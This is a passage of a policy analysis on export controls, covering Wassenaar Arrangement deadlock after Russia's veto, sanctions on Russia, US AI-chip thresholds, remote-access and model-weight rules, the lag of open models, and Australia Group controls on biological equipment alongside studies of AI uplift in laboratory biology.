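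EU law gives Russia a further reason to object. According to National Law Review, EU sanctions ban the sale to Russia of everything on the EU dual-use list. That list normally copies Wassenaar's, so by agreeing to a new Wassenaar entry, Russia would help extend the embargo against itself.

### Thirty-nine governments against one buyer

The United States announced its first controls on the day of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the EU, Britain, Japan and others soon adopted similar ones. The coalition grew to 39 governments: the 27 EU members, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein.

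Thirty-five of Wassenaar's 42 members joined the coalition. Apart from Russia and Ukraine, the members that stayed out were Argentina, India, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey. The coalition also included Taiwan, the leading producer of advanced chips, which does not belong to Wassenaar.

The governments could move quickly partly because they already had common lists. Brockmann notes that the United States, the EU and their partners based their restrictions partly on the supplier groups' lists. Russia had agreed to many of those entries as a member of those groups.

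Russian weapons also contain many parts that are too ordinary for a dual-use list. Coalition governments controlled these parts by customs code, the number that traders everywhere use to declare goods. BIS's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) describes this as a new approach to controlling low-technology goods. A customs code is much cruder than a control list entry because it covers a whole class of products whatever their performance. But customs officers can read the code from the paperwork, and investigators can compare it with trade statistics.

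The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan combined the most important codes in a Common High Priority List, which had 50 codes by February 2024. They ranked them in tiers, with integrated circuits at the top and some bearings and machine tools lower down. They used parts recovered from the battlefield to help decide what to add. In February 2025, for example, the Council of the EU (2025) extended its controls on Belarus, Russia's ally, to more items that Russia had used in the war.

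### What Russia could still buy

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, examined parts from 27 Russian weapons and other military systems for its report *Silicon Lifeline* (2022). It found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. At least 80 kinds were already subject to American export controls. Russia had built most of these weapons before the invasion, so the study is good evidence that Russia depended on foreign parts and that some got past earlier controls, but it is little evidence of whether the new embargo worked.

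In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), the Kyiv School of Economics and an international group of sanctions experts used Russian customs data and found that Russia imported about $8.8 billion worth of the priority goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 per cent less than in a comparable period before the sanctions. Imports of a wider set of components important to military production fell by nearly 30 per cent. Imports had dropped sharply in the months after the invasion, then recovered as Russian buyers found new routes, largely through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

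*The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), a European Bank for Reconstruction and Development paper, looked for Western goods being rerouted to Russia through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It found that Western exports to these countries rose as direct exports to Russia fell, and that the three countries sold more to Russia. The amounts were small compared with the lost direct trade, but even a small shipment of chips can be enough for many missiles.

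These values overstate what Russia received if its suppliers raised their prices. A 2025 study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for goods under Western export controls rose by 87 per cent on average between 2021 and 2024, against 9 per cent for other buyers. If all of Russia's suppliers had raised prices that much, a 10 per cent fall in spending would mean it received about half as many goods. The two studies cover different years and suppliers, and some of the increase may reflect purchases of better products, so the studies don't establish a fall that large. Still, the controls seem to have cost Russia more than the customs values suggest.

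The embargo thus raised the cost of Russia's weapons programme without stopping it, much as the Office of Technology Assessment expected of export controls in 1994. To estimate how many missiles or drones the embargo kept Russia from building, researchers would need Russia's production plans and records of its stocks of parts. Russia's adjustments also complicate the estimate, since a factory that cannot get one chip may redesign the circuit around another.

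China was the largest gap in the embargo. In November 2026 it imposed new export controls on parts that Russia uses to build and operate Shahed drones (The Moscow Times, *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia*, 2026). Ukraine welcomed them. The controls could matter more than another round of Western restrictions if China enforces them, though buyers may again find intermediaries.

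The coalition also keeps restricting more buyers. That month the EU tightened its controls on 15 more Russian organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). The EU also delisted one organisation that had stopped the conduct it was listed for and had given credible assurances that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia.

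### From a shared draft to national law

Wassenaar members had been discussing controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing. When they could not add these new technologies to the common list, many of them adopted matching controls separately. These controls have little to do with sales to Russia.

SIPRI argues that Wassenaar continued to serve as a drafting forum, since some controls discussed there later became national and EU law. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the American rule of 6 September 2024, offers slight support for this. It explains that officials usually created new entries but changed existing ones where "the proposal" applied to them, which suggests that they were working from a text governments had already discussed together. BIS attributes the controls to extensive discussions with international partners but does not say where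 these took place.

The rule requires a licence to export the new items to every destination, but an exception lets American firms ship them without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. This rewards governments for matching American controls, because their companies can buy American equipment with less delay. *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (Barker, 2024) calls the result a new plurilateral control regime.

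No member can veto a control under this arrangement, but the United States decides which countries' rules are equivalent. BIS makes that decision and publishes it for each item. Another government can adopt its own version of an entry, but it cannot make BIS accept that version as equivalent.

American law treats these controls as temporary in one respect, because the United States must still, according to the rule, try to add the technologies to the relevant supplier group's list. The controls were needed because the group, itself meant as a stopgap for treaties, had become too slow.

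The EU faced a legal problem that the United States did not. The Commission may update the common EU list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted through treaties or as members of the supplier groups. A Russian veto in Wassenaar therefore also blocked the usual way of adding items to that list, although each member state could still act alone.

The Commission's solution was to act on members' commitments without waiting for Wassenaar to agree as a group. On 23 May 2025 the 27 member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission updated the EU control list on 8 September, explaining that its powers covered items that members had committed to control but Wassenaar had not yet listed. It put these items, including quantum computers and some advanced chips, in a separate series of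 entries.

This reading of the law is ingenious but open to question. The regulation refers to commitments that states have accepted "as members" of a group, which could easily mean commitments that the group itself has agreed. Cyprus is not a member of Wassenaar, so the 27 EU states cannot all have accepted the commitments as members. But neither the European Parliament nor the Council stopped the update. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) cites a briefing by the parliament's research service that openly described the update as a way around Russia's veto.

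The EU used the same method again in 2026, when the member states reported another set of commitments on 15 April. The resulting controls took effect on 20 November and cover semiconductor items, equipment for 3D printing explosive and propellant devices, certain heat-resistant ceramics, and technology for gas turbine compressors. The Commission also removed quantum computers, which it had added earlier, from a general entry on technology, but kept narrower controls on the know-how for their main parts.

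### How long the detour took

No government has published when Russia first blocked each item, so the table counts from two possible dates: the Wassenaar plenary that ended on 1 December 2022 (the first after the invasion) and the plenary a year later. The national dates come from CSIS, and in some countries the rules took effect somewhat later.

| Measure | Date | Months from the 2022 plenary | Months from the 2023 plenary |
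|---|---|---|---|
| French controls | 2 February 2024 | 14 | 2 |
| British controls | 11 March 2024 | 15 | 3 |
| Canadian controls | 19 June 2024 | 19 | 7 |
| Italian controls | 1 July 2024 | 19 | 7 |
| American rule | 6 September 2024 | 21 | 9 |
| Norwegian controls | 3 October 2024 | 22 | 10 |
| EU-wide controls | 15 November 2025 | 35 | 23 |

The EU was slowest even though it had recognised the problem early. The Commission proposed a common approach in January 2024, but the member states took 16 months to confirm the necessary commitments. The controls came into force less than six months later, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025).

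The veto delayed EU controls by less than those 35 or 23 months, because an agreed change also takes time to reach EU law. Wassenaar's decisions of late 2023 entered the EU list in November 2024. If Russia had let the other items through at the same meeting, they would probably have entered the list then too, and the EU would have had common controls a year earlier. If the proposals were ready in 2022, the delay was closer to two years.

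EU procedure explains only a small part of the delay. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists six updates to the control list between 2021 and 2025, each taking about two or three months from adoption to publication. When the Commission removed Russia from the EU's general export permits in May 2022, it published the change the next day. The longer delay over quantum computers and chips came from getting 27 governments to agree. One refusal would presumably have held up the common commitments, so the EU avoided Russia's veto but still needed unanimity among a smaller group.

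### Different texts and missing members

The first matching controls were uneven, as BIS's tables of countries eligible for the licence exception show. In September 2024 BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) listed Canada, Italy and Britain as eligible for the whole of an entry on quantum-computing electronics, but Australia and France for only one part of it and Germany for a few parts. A buyer refused an item in America might therefore have been able to order it from a French supplier without the same licensing check.

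For 3D printers that make metal parts, only Italy and Britain qualified at first. Finland, Norway and the Netherlands had joined them by 2 December, according to BIS. Germany, home to several leading makers of these machines, still had not qualified. BIS had not accepted any German control as equivalent, though Germany may have had a relevant one.

The differences were especially awkward inside the EU. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven member states that have their own lists of emerging technologies. These lists may differ in language, legal form and coverage. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the Commission, pointed out that a company could move goods freely from a country that controlled them to one that did not, and export them from there. More than 21 months passed between the French controls and the EU-wide ones.

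The common EU list has closed much of that gap. Norway also copies the list into national law, as Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026) notes, so the benefit extends beyond the EU. But separate national lists still exist, and the Commission published a new compilation of them in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

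Matching controls also leave out some countries that a Wassenaar decision would have included. Members such as India and Turkey would have promised to apply a new Wassenaar entry, but they have made no such promise about American or European ones. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce stringent controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members but have adopted controls similar to Wassenaar's, and such countries can copy one international list more easily than they can choose among several national ones.

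Members also lose information about refused exports. Wassenaar's regular reports on refusals cover items on its own list, so a member that refuses to export an item controlled only under its national rules need not tell the whole group. Close allies can tell each other privately, but a supplier they don't tell may approve the sale without knowing that anyone has refused it.

These losses should be weighed against having no control at all, since Russia was not going to agree to the common entry. Matching controls probably provide most of the benefit of a Wassenaar decision for technologies that only a few allied countries make. They are less effective for items such as ordinary machine tools, which many countries can supply.

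### Proposals to replace Wassenaar

Some governments and companies wanted to go further. In January 2024, according to CSIS, the United States and the EU discussed "Wassenaar minus one", which would have meant excluding Russia or continuing without it. In April 2024, Japan's economy ministry wrote that the export control framework was "at a turning point". It proposed stronger catch-all controls and more cooperation with non-members such as Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines.

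Industry groups disagreed about the remedy. VDMA, which represents European engineering firms, wanted Wassenaar's members to apply the proposals they had discussed even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish industry associations preferred a separate EU regime. The American Chamber of Commerce in the EU worried that smaller companies would struggle with conflicting national rules.

CSIS reports that experts favour smaller groups modelled on the G7, plus important technology producers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. Such a group could decide faster and share information more freely. But European governments feared that a new body would openly target China and put their trade at risk. Many countries have also tied their laws to Wassenaar's lists, so moving to a successor would require them to change their laws as well as their diplomacy.

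By June 2026, SIPRI found that the proposals had gained little support. The United States, an obvious candidate to lead a new group, had also become less interested in cooperation. In March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced contact with foreign governments. Reduced contact also threatens the matching controls, because somebody has to negotiate the texts that governments then copy. The EU's further additions in 2026 show that European governments could continue without the United States, but not that they could replace its technical staff and intelligence.

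Wassenaar's officials emphasise its use as a public reference. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, called the control lists "a public good" available to any country. He told parties to the Arms Trade Treaty that Wassenaar held regular discussions with 45 non-member countries, and he welcomed a proposal for treaty members to discuss control lists. A list that is not updated remains useful for ordinary weapons and established technologies, but becomes less useful as new products appear.

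### China and the latest plenary

Chinese membership would improve coverage but probably make agreement harder. A diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post (*Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2026) that China had never applied, which contradicts SIPRI's account of a stalled application. The newspaper cites a 2015 report in which Saferworld, a non-governmental organisation, considered a Chinese application unlikely until the missile regime admitted China. That supports the diplomat's account, unless China made an earlier approach that the two sides understood differently.

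China is not a member of Wassenaar, but it held five rounds of talks with the arrangement, the last in 2008, and has drawn on its lists for some of its own controls. Its foreign ministry has accused certain countries of trying to turn the existing export control groups into a new CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor.

The United States and Japan might strongly oppose an application from China. If China joined, it could block controls on chipmaking tools and other technologies the United States wants to keep from it. If it stays out, its industry may still gradually weaken the list, because members consider an item's availability elsewhere when deciding whether to control it. For advanced chips and quantum computers, a Chinese veto would probably do more immediate damage than China's absence does now. For drones and other goods that China already exports in large numbers, a common list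 without China has much less effect.

With Russia present, members still agreed on some changes to the control lists at the plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updates to entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members removed underwater vision systems and certain temperature sensors because these no longer had military significance. Of the supplier groups' latest changes that the EU carried into its own law, several of the most important for industry relaxed controls. For example, the threshold for one common type of industrial laser rose from one kilowatt to two.

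Without such updates, exporters would need licences for increasingly ordinary goods. But the chair's statement mentions neither a new control on quantum computers nor any failed proposal. The members agreed to meet again in Vienna in December 2026. South Korea will chair the meeting, and Russia will still be entitled to vote.

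## Chips and model weights

AI chips are the best current example of a product that only a few allied countries can make. The record of the supplier groups suggests that exporters can best keep an item from a buyer when few firms make it, officials can count it as it moves, and the buyer would need years to find or build a substitute. AI chips meet these conditions fairly well, but model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, mostly do not.

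### Who makes an AI chip

An AI chip does many multiplications and additions in parallel. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design many of the leading chips but do not manufacture them. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints the circuits on silicon wafers. The most advanced circuits require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A few memory makers, mainly South Korean, supply stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging firm joins the memory to the processor.

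The United States can control chips made in Taiwan through its foreign direct product rule, which requires American licenses for certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. It therefore did not need a supplier group to restrict finished chips, but it did need Dutch and Japanese cooperation to restrict chipmaking tools.

American rules also place duties on foundries and packagers, because almost every advanced chip passes through one of them. In January 2025, BIS set out checks for these firms in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the chip's designer has approved or authorised status. In November 2026, BIS cut the number of ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim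 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### How Nvidia designed chips around the threshold

The first American controls, of 7 October 2022, used two measurements. The first was a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was handling. BIS now calls this total processing performance, or TPP. Multiplying by length makes speeds at different lengths comparable, because a chip can usually handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The second was how fast the chip exchanged data with other chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its data transfer rate was at least 600 gigabytes a second.

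Nvidia rates its A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Link speed (GB a second) | Covered by 2022 threshold | Covered by 2023 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

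Nvidia made the A800 for China by slowing the A100's links to other chips without reducing its computing speed. Slower links matter when thousands of chips train one model together.

A year later BIS closed this gap in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself. It also covered any chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92, a new measure that divides the score by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design in half, each half would have scored only 2,496 but had the same density, so the new rule would have covered both.

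Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" of weaker chips that exporters could sell only after notifying BIS. The zone started at a score of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly avoided even the notification requirement.

The H20 did arithmetic at less than half the A100's speed but could read its memory about twice as fast. Memory speed often limits how quickly a trained model produces text, so a chip that was poor for training could still be very good for running models. The 2023 threshold did not measure memory speed. In April 2025 the United States told Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a licence, and that summer it agreed to let sales resume.

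BIS took twelve months to respond to the A800, which is quick compared with the three years Wassenaar can take to add a technology to its list. But Nvidia took only weeks to offer the A800. With a numerical threshold, honest firms know exactly what they may sell, and their designers can make chips that fall just below it.

### The H200 and China's refusal to buy

In 2026 the United States changed the rule to suit existing products. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for sales to China of chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, the H200 scores 15,832 and the MI325X scores 20,800, which is just under the new limit. The H200's score is more than three times the 2023 threshold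 and nearly seven times the H20's score.

Officials now review each application individually. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American customers. Its shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. President Trump also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on advanced chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers.

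Few chips reached China at first. By May the United States had approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The companies had held back after guidance from their own government, which wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the H200. In July a US official called the exports "minimal".

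Sales then rose, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, while several internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000, each chip would have cost $4,000, but an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either most of the waiting chips were not part of that quarter's sales, or the count is too high.

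On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments, without explaining why. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already refused most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). For much of 2026, China's government was therefore limiting the trade more than the US government was.

### Renting chips in other countries

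Chinese companies could rent AI chips abroad instead of importing them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and firms there built data centres that sold computing time to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says some of these chips probably also went on to China, but notes that renting seemed to be legal. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

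*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS also added a licence requirement for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Such a requirement already applied to about 40 other countries.

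The limit of 12 million equals about 758 H200s. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, a plausible rate for training, these chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3.2 model. A data centre at the limit could repeat that training in five to six months. Repeating the training of OpenAI's GPT-5 would take about seven years, based on Epoch's more speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The limit therefore restricts the largest training runs but still allows smaller ones that can produce capable models. A company might also rent from several data centres that are not linked.

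The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS now maintains that its 2023 controls already covered some of this business. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it has told companies that read those controls more narrowly to report their own violations.

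### Estimates of smuggling and Chinese production

Researchers have to estimate chip smuggling by extrapolating from known cases. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving.

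A better estimate could compare each country's chip imports with the chips its data centres operate. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a centre imported many chips but used little electricity, its operator would need to explain where the chips had gone. Officials can make this comparison because chips are countable, but they still have to inspect the building.

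Chinese production is also uncertain. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He was defending the controls and did not explain how his agency reached the figure. The estimate is more than a year old, and Chinese capacity may have grown since then.

Analysts usually start with factory capacity when they estimate AI chip output. Suppose a factory devotes 1,000 wafers a month to AI chips, each wafer holds 80 processors, and 30 per cent of these work. That gives 288,000 working processors a year, or 144,000 chips if each chip combines two. If the share that works rises to 50 per cent, output reaches 240,000 chips with no new machines. Outsiders rarely know this share, so two careful estimates can differ greatly. Memory supply may also limit output to less than these figures, which is one reason the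 United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

A count of chips does not measure computing power either, since one chip may be several times faster than another. To judge how much time the controls have gained, we would need to know Chinese output by chip type, how the share of processors that work has changed over time, and what Chinese firms would have bought without the controls.

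### The American rule on model weights

Training a model takes months and a great deal of money, but the result is a file that can fit on a portable drive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sending the file abroad is an intangible transfer that leaves the original with the sender, so counting files does not show how many copies exist.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control transfers of model weights through its AI Diffusion Rule, which also set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. The rule created a control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The control also covered some weights that companies produced abroad using American technology. BIS exempted published weights, as export controls generally exempt published information.

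Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the entry on weights and added no other control on them, relying instead on restricting access to the chips. The older end-use controls might still apply to a developer that knows a buyer wants a model for a weapons programme.

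The threshold for weights would have been difficult to maintain, because the amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used less than a tenth as many to train Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index of model capability in January 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025.

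A licence requirement also does not stop theft. Companies that keep their weights private already have a commercial reason to guard them, and they mostly sell access to a model without handing over the weights. The control would have mattered most when a company wanted to store its weights in a foreign data centre, because officials could have made good security a condition of the licence.

### How soon an open model catches up

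Openly published weights limit what controls on private weights can achieve. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with Epoch's earlier estimate of three months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 152, which Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed the previous November. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the lag for any one model is less reliable than the average.

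*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML coding benchmark, gives a longer lag on some tests. It measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a given score, using 17 sets of tests. The gap was four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably more reliable. They may exaggerate the gap a little, because the companies that host open models for testers sometimes run them badly.

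Even ten months is less time than any of the four supplier groups needed to agree on its first common list. The nuclear group took 18 months and the Australia Group took at least 15. The recent matching controls on quantum computers and chipmaking tools took up to 35 months to cover the whole EU. If governments began negotiating only after a dangerous model appeared, an open model would probably match it before they finished.

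This comparison is a little unfair to supplier groups, because they could agree in advance that every new model above the threshold needs a licence from the day its developer finishes it. But such a rule would still delay a buyer only until somebody published an equivalent model, and nobody can recall published weights. For a weapons use that depends on one particular ability, that would be a single delay of perhaps four to ten months.

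The publishers would also have to join the group. Moonshot and Z.ai, which made several of the best open models in Epoch's table, are Chinese, and China belongs to only one of the four existing groups. American companies have published open models too, but a group without China would cover few of the strongest ones. It would still cover most of the leading closed models.

### Whether chip controls limit weapons

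The case for chip controls as a weapons measure is that training and running advanced models take a great deal of computing power. The uses BIS wants to prevent include improving weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A government that cannot get thousands of good chips will train fewer and weaker models. It can also run fewer copies at once, which matters for tasks such as searching millions of computers for flaws. Because there are so few foundries and memory makers, suppliers may be able to keep restricting access for years.

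The controls are much less effective against a weapons programme that needs only one capable model. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights. A laboratory could download an open model and run it on a single eight-chip server, about a hundredth of what the new limit allows a foreign data centre to rent out. Many weapons don't need such chips, since countries built nuclear weapons with far weaker computers and the Shahed drones use cheap commercial parts.

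Denying chips to a country may also speed up its own chip production. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials approved the H200 partly to slow China's move to its own chips. That argument has some force, since a Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has less reason to help Huawei improve. But China's government turned away most of the H200s, so it evidently wanted to build up its own industry even when American chips were available. Restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory still make it harder to build that industry.

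Several of the rules have aims much broader than weapons. BIS justified its October 2023 controls as needed to keep China from modernising its military in general. One of the two stated aims of the December 2024 rules was to restrict China's development of its own semiconductor industry, according to Mondaq's *BIS Unveils New Semiconductor Rules Against China* (2024). Kessler defended the H200 sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026).

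We can separate these aims by asking whether a reliable assurance about end use would be enough to obtain a licence. Under an ordinary non-proliferation control, it often would be. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese hospital that let inspectors watch every calculation could still lose its order because American customers were waiting for the same chip. The November rule is closer to a test of end use in that it exempts systems that only recommend products or other content to customers, but otherwise it depends mainly on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered.

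The difference would matter if Washington wanted other producers to join a supplier group for AI chips. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have good reason to refuse a sale that would help a nuclear or biological weapons programme, but much less reason to give up sales so that American customers get chips first.

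## Biological equipment, synthetic DNA and design software

A laboratory can download a published AI model and run it on a single server, so controls on chips and model weights will not stop someone who wants a biological weapon from getting the model's advice. Governments can still try to control the other things that person would need, such as organisms, equipment and synthetic DNA. How much these controls would achieve depends partly on how hard the laboratory work remains with a model's help.

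### How much AI helps in the laboratory

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which tested tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI models outperformed both experts and novices with only the internet.

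AI helped novices much less when they had to work with their hands. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and the models' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off.

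Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

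Other measures mostly favoured the AI group. Sixty-nine per cent of its members learnt to keep cells alive, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped at all, but a very large effect is unlikely.

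Lack of manual skill probably explains part of the failure, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Bad advice was another cause. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarises a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' transcripts, which found that the models were frequently wrong. Newer models may give better advice even if they cannot teach someone to handle cells, so the trial is a weak guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. No similar laboratory trial of newer models appears to be public.

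For newer models, the main evidence is therefore their developers' conclusions from their own tests. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the safety report for its Mythos 5 model that a version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. These judgements concern well-resourced groups, whereas the trial measured novices.

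The trial also cannot show how much supplier controls matter, because the researchers gave every participant a stocked laboratory. Most novices still failed because they lacked skill, and export controls can restrict access to training or advice only when it crosses a border.

### What the Australia Group lists

The Australia Group covers most of the physical inputs but not the AI models used to design biological molecules. Its list gives technical thresholds but not the number of companies that make each item, so the table describes the kinds of supplier.

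| Item | On the group's lists | Who supplies it | What an export licence can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens | Since 1992 | Laboratories and culture collections; many also occur in nature | Shipments of cultures abroad |
| Fermenters of 20 litres or more | Since 2002; larger ones since about 1993 | Firms that equip vaccine, drug and food producers | Imports for a foreign state's production plant |
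| DNA synthesizers | By 2020 | Laboratory instrument makers | The sale of a machine abroad, but not its later misuse |
| Synthesizer software | Since 2021 | Mostly the same makers | Transfers abroad of unpublished software |
| DNA made to order | Only certain genetic material, by 2020 | Commercial DNA companies | Some foreign orders |
| Biological design models | No | Universities and companies, which often publish them | Little, unless the exporter knows of a weapons use |

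The entry for fermenters, which companies use to grow microbes or cells in quantity, is the most traditional. It addresses the case of a government that wants to produce an agent on a large scale and has to import the equipment. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) only proposes alerting industry about smaller fermenters, especially about large combined orders.

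Controls on DNA synthesizers, which build DNA from a digital sequence, have changed faster. An Australia Group list from a few years ago covered machines that could make DNA longer than 1,500 bases with an error rate below 5 per cent. By October 2025 members had lowered the length to 500 bases and dropped the error-rate condition. They have also added machines that make peptides, the short chains from which proteins are built. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) added the control on peptide synthesizers to US rules in December 2024.

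The group moved quickly on software for DNA synthesizers, partly because it already had an entry for the machines. The United States proposed a control on 6 November 2020, and members provisionally accepted one in May 2021. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they adopted it on 6 August, nine months after the American proposal, under a procedure in which a decision stands if nobody objects by a set date. The American rule followed on 5 October.

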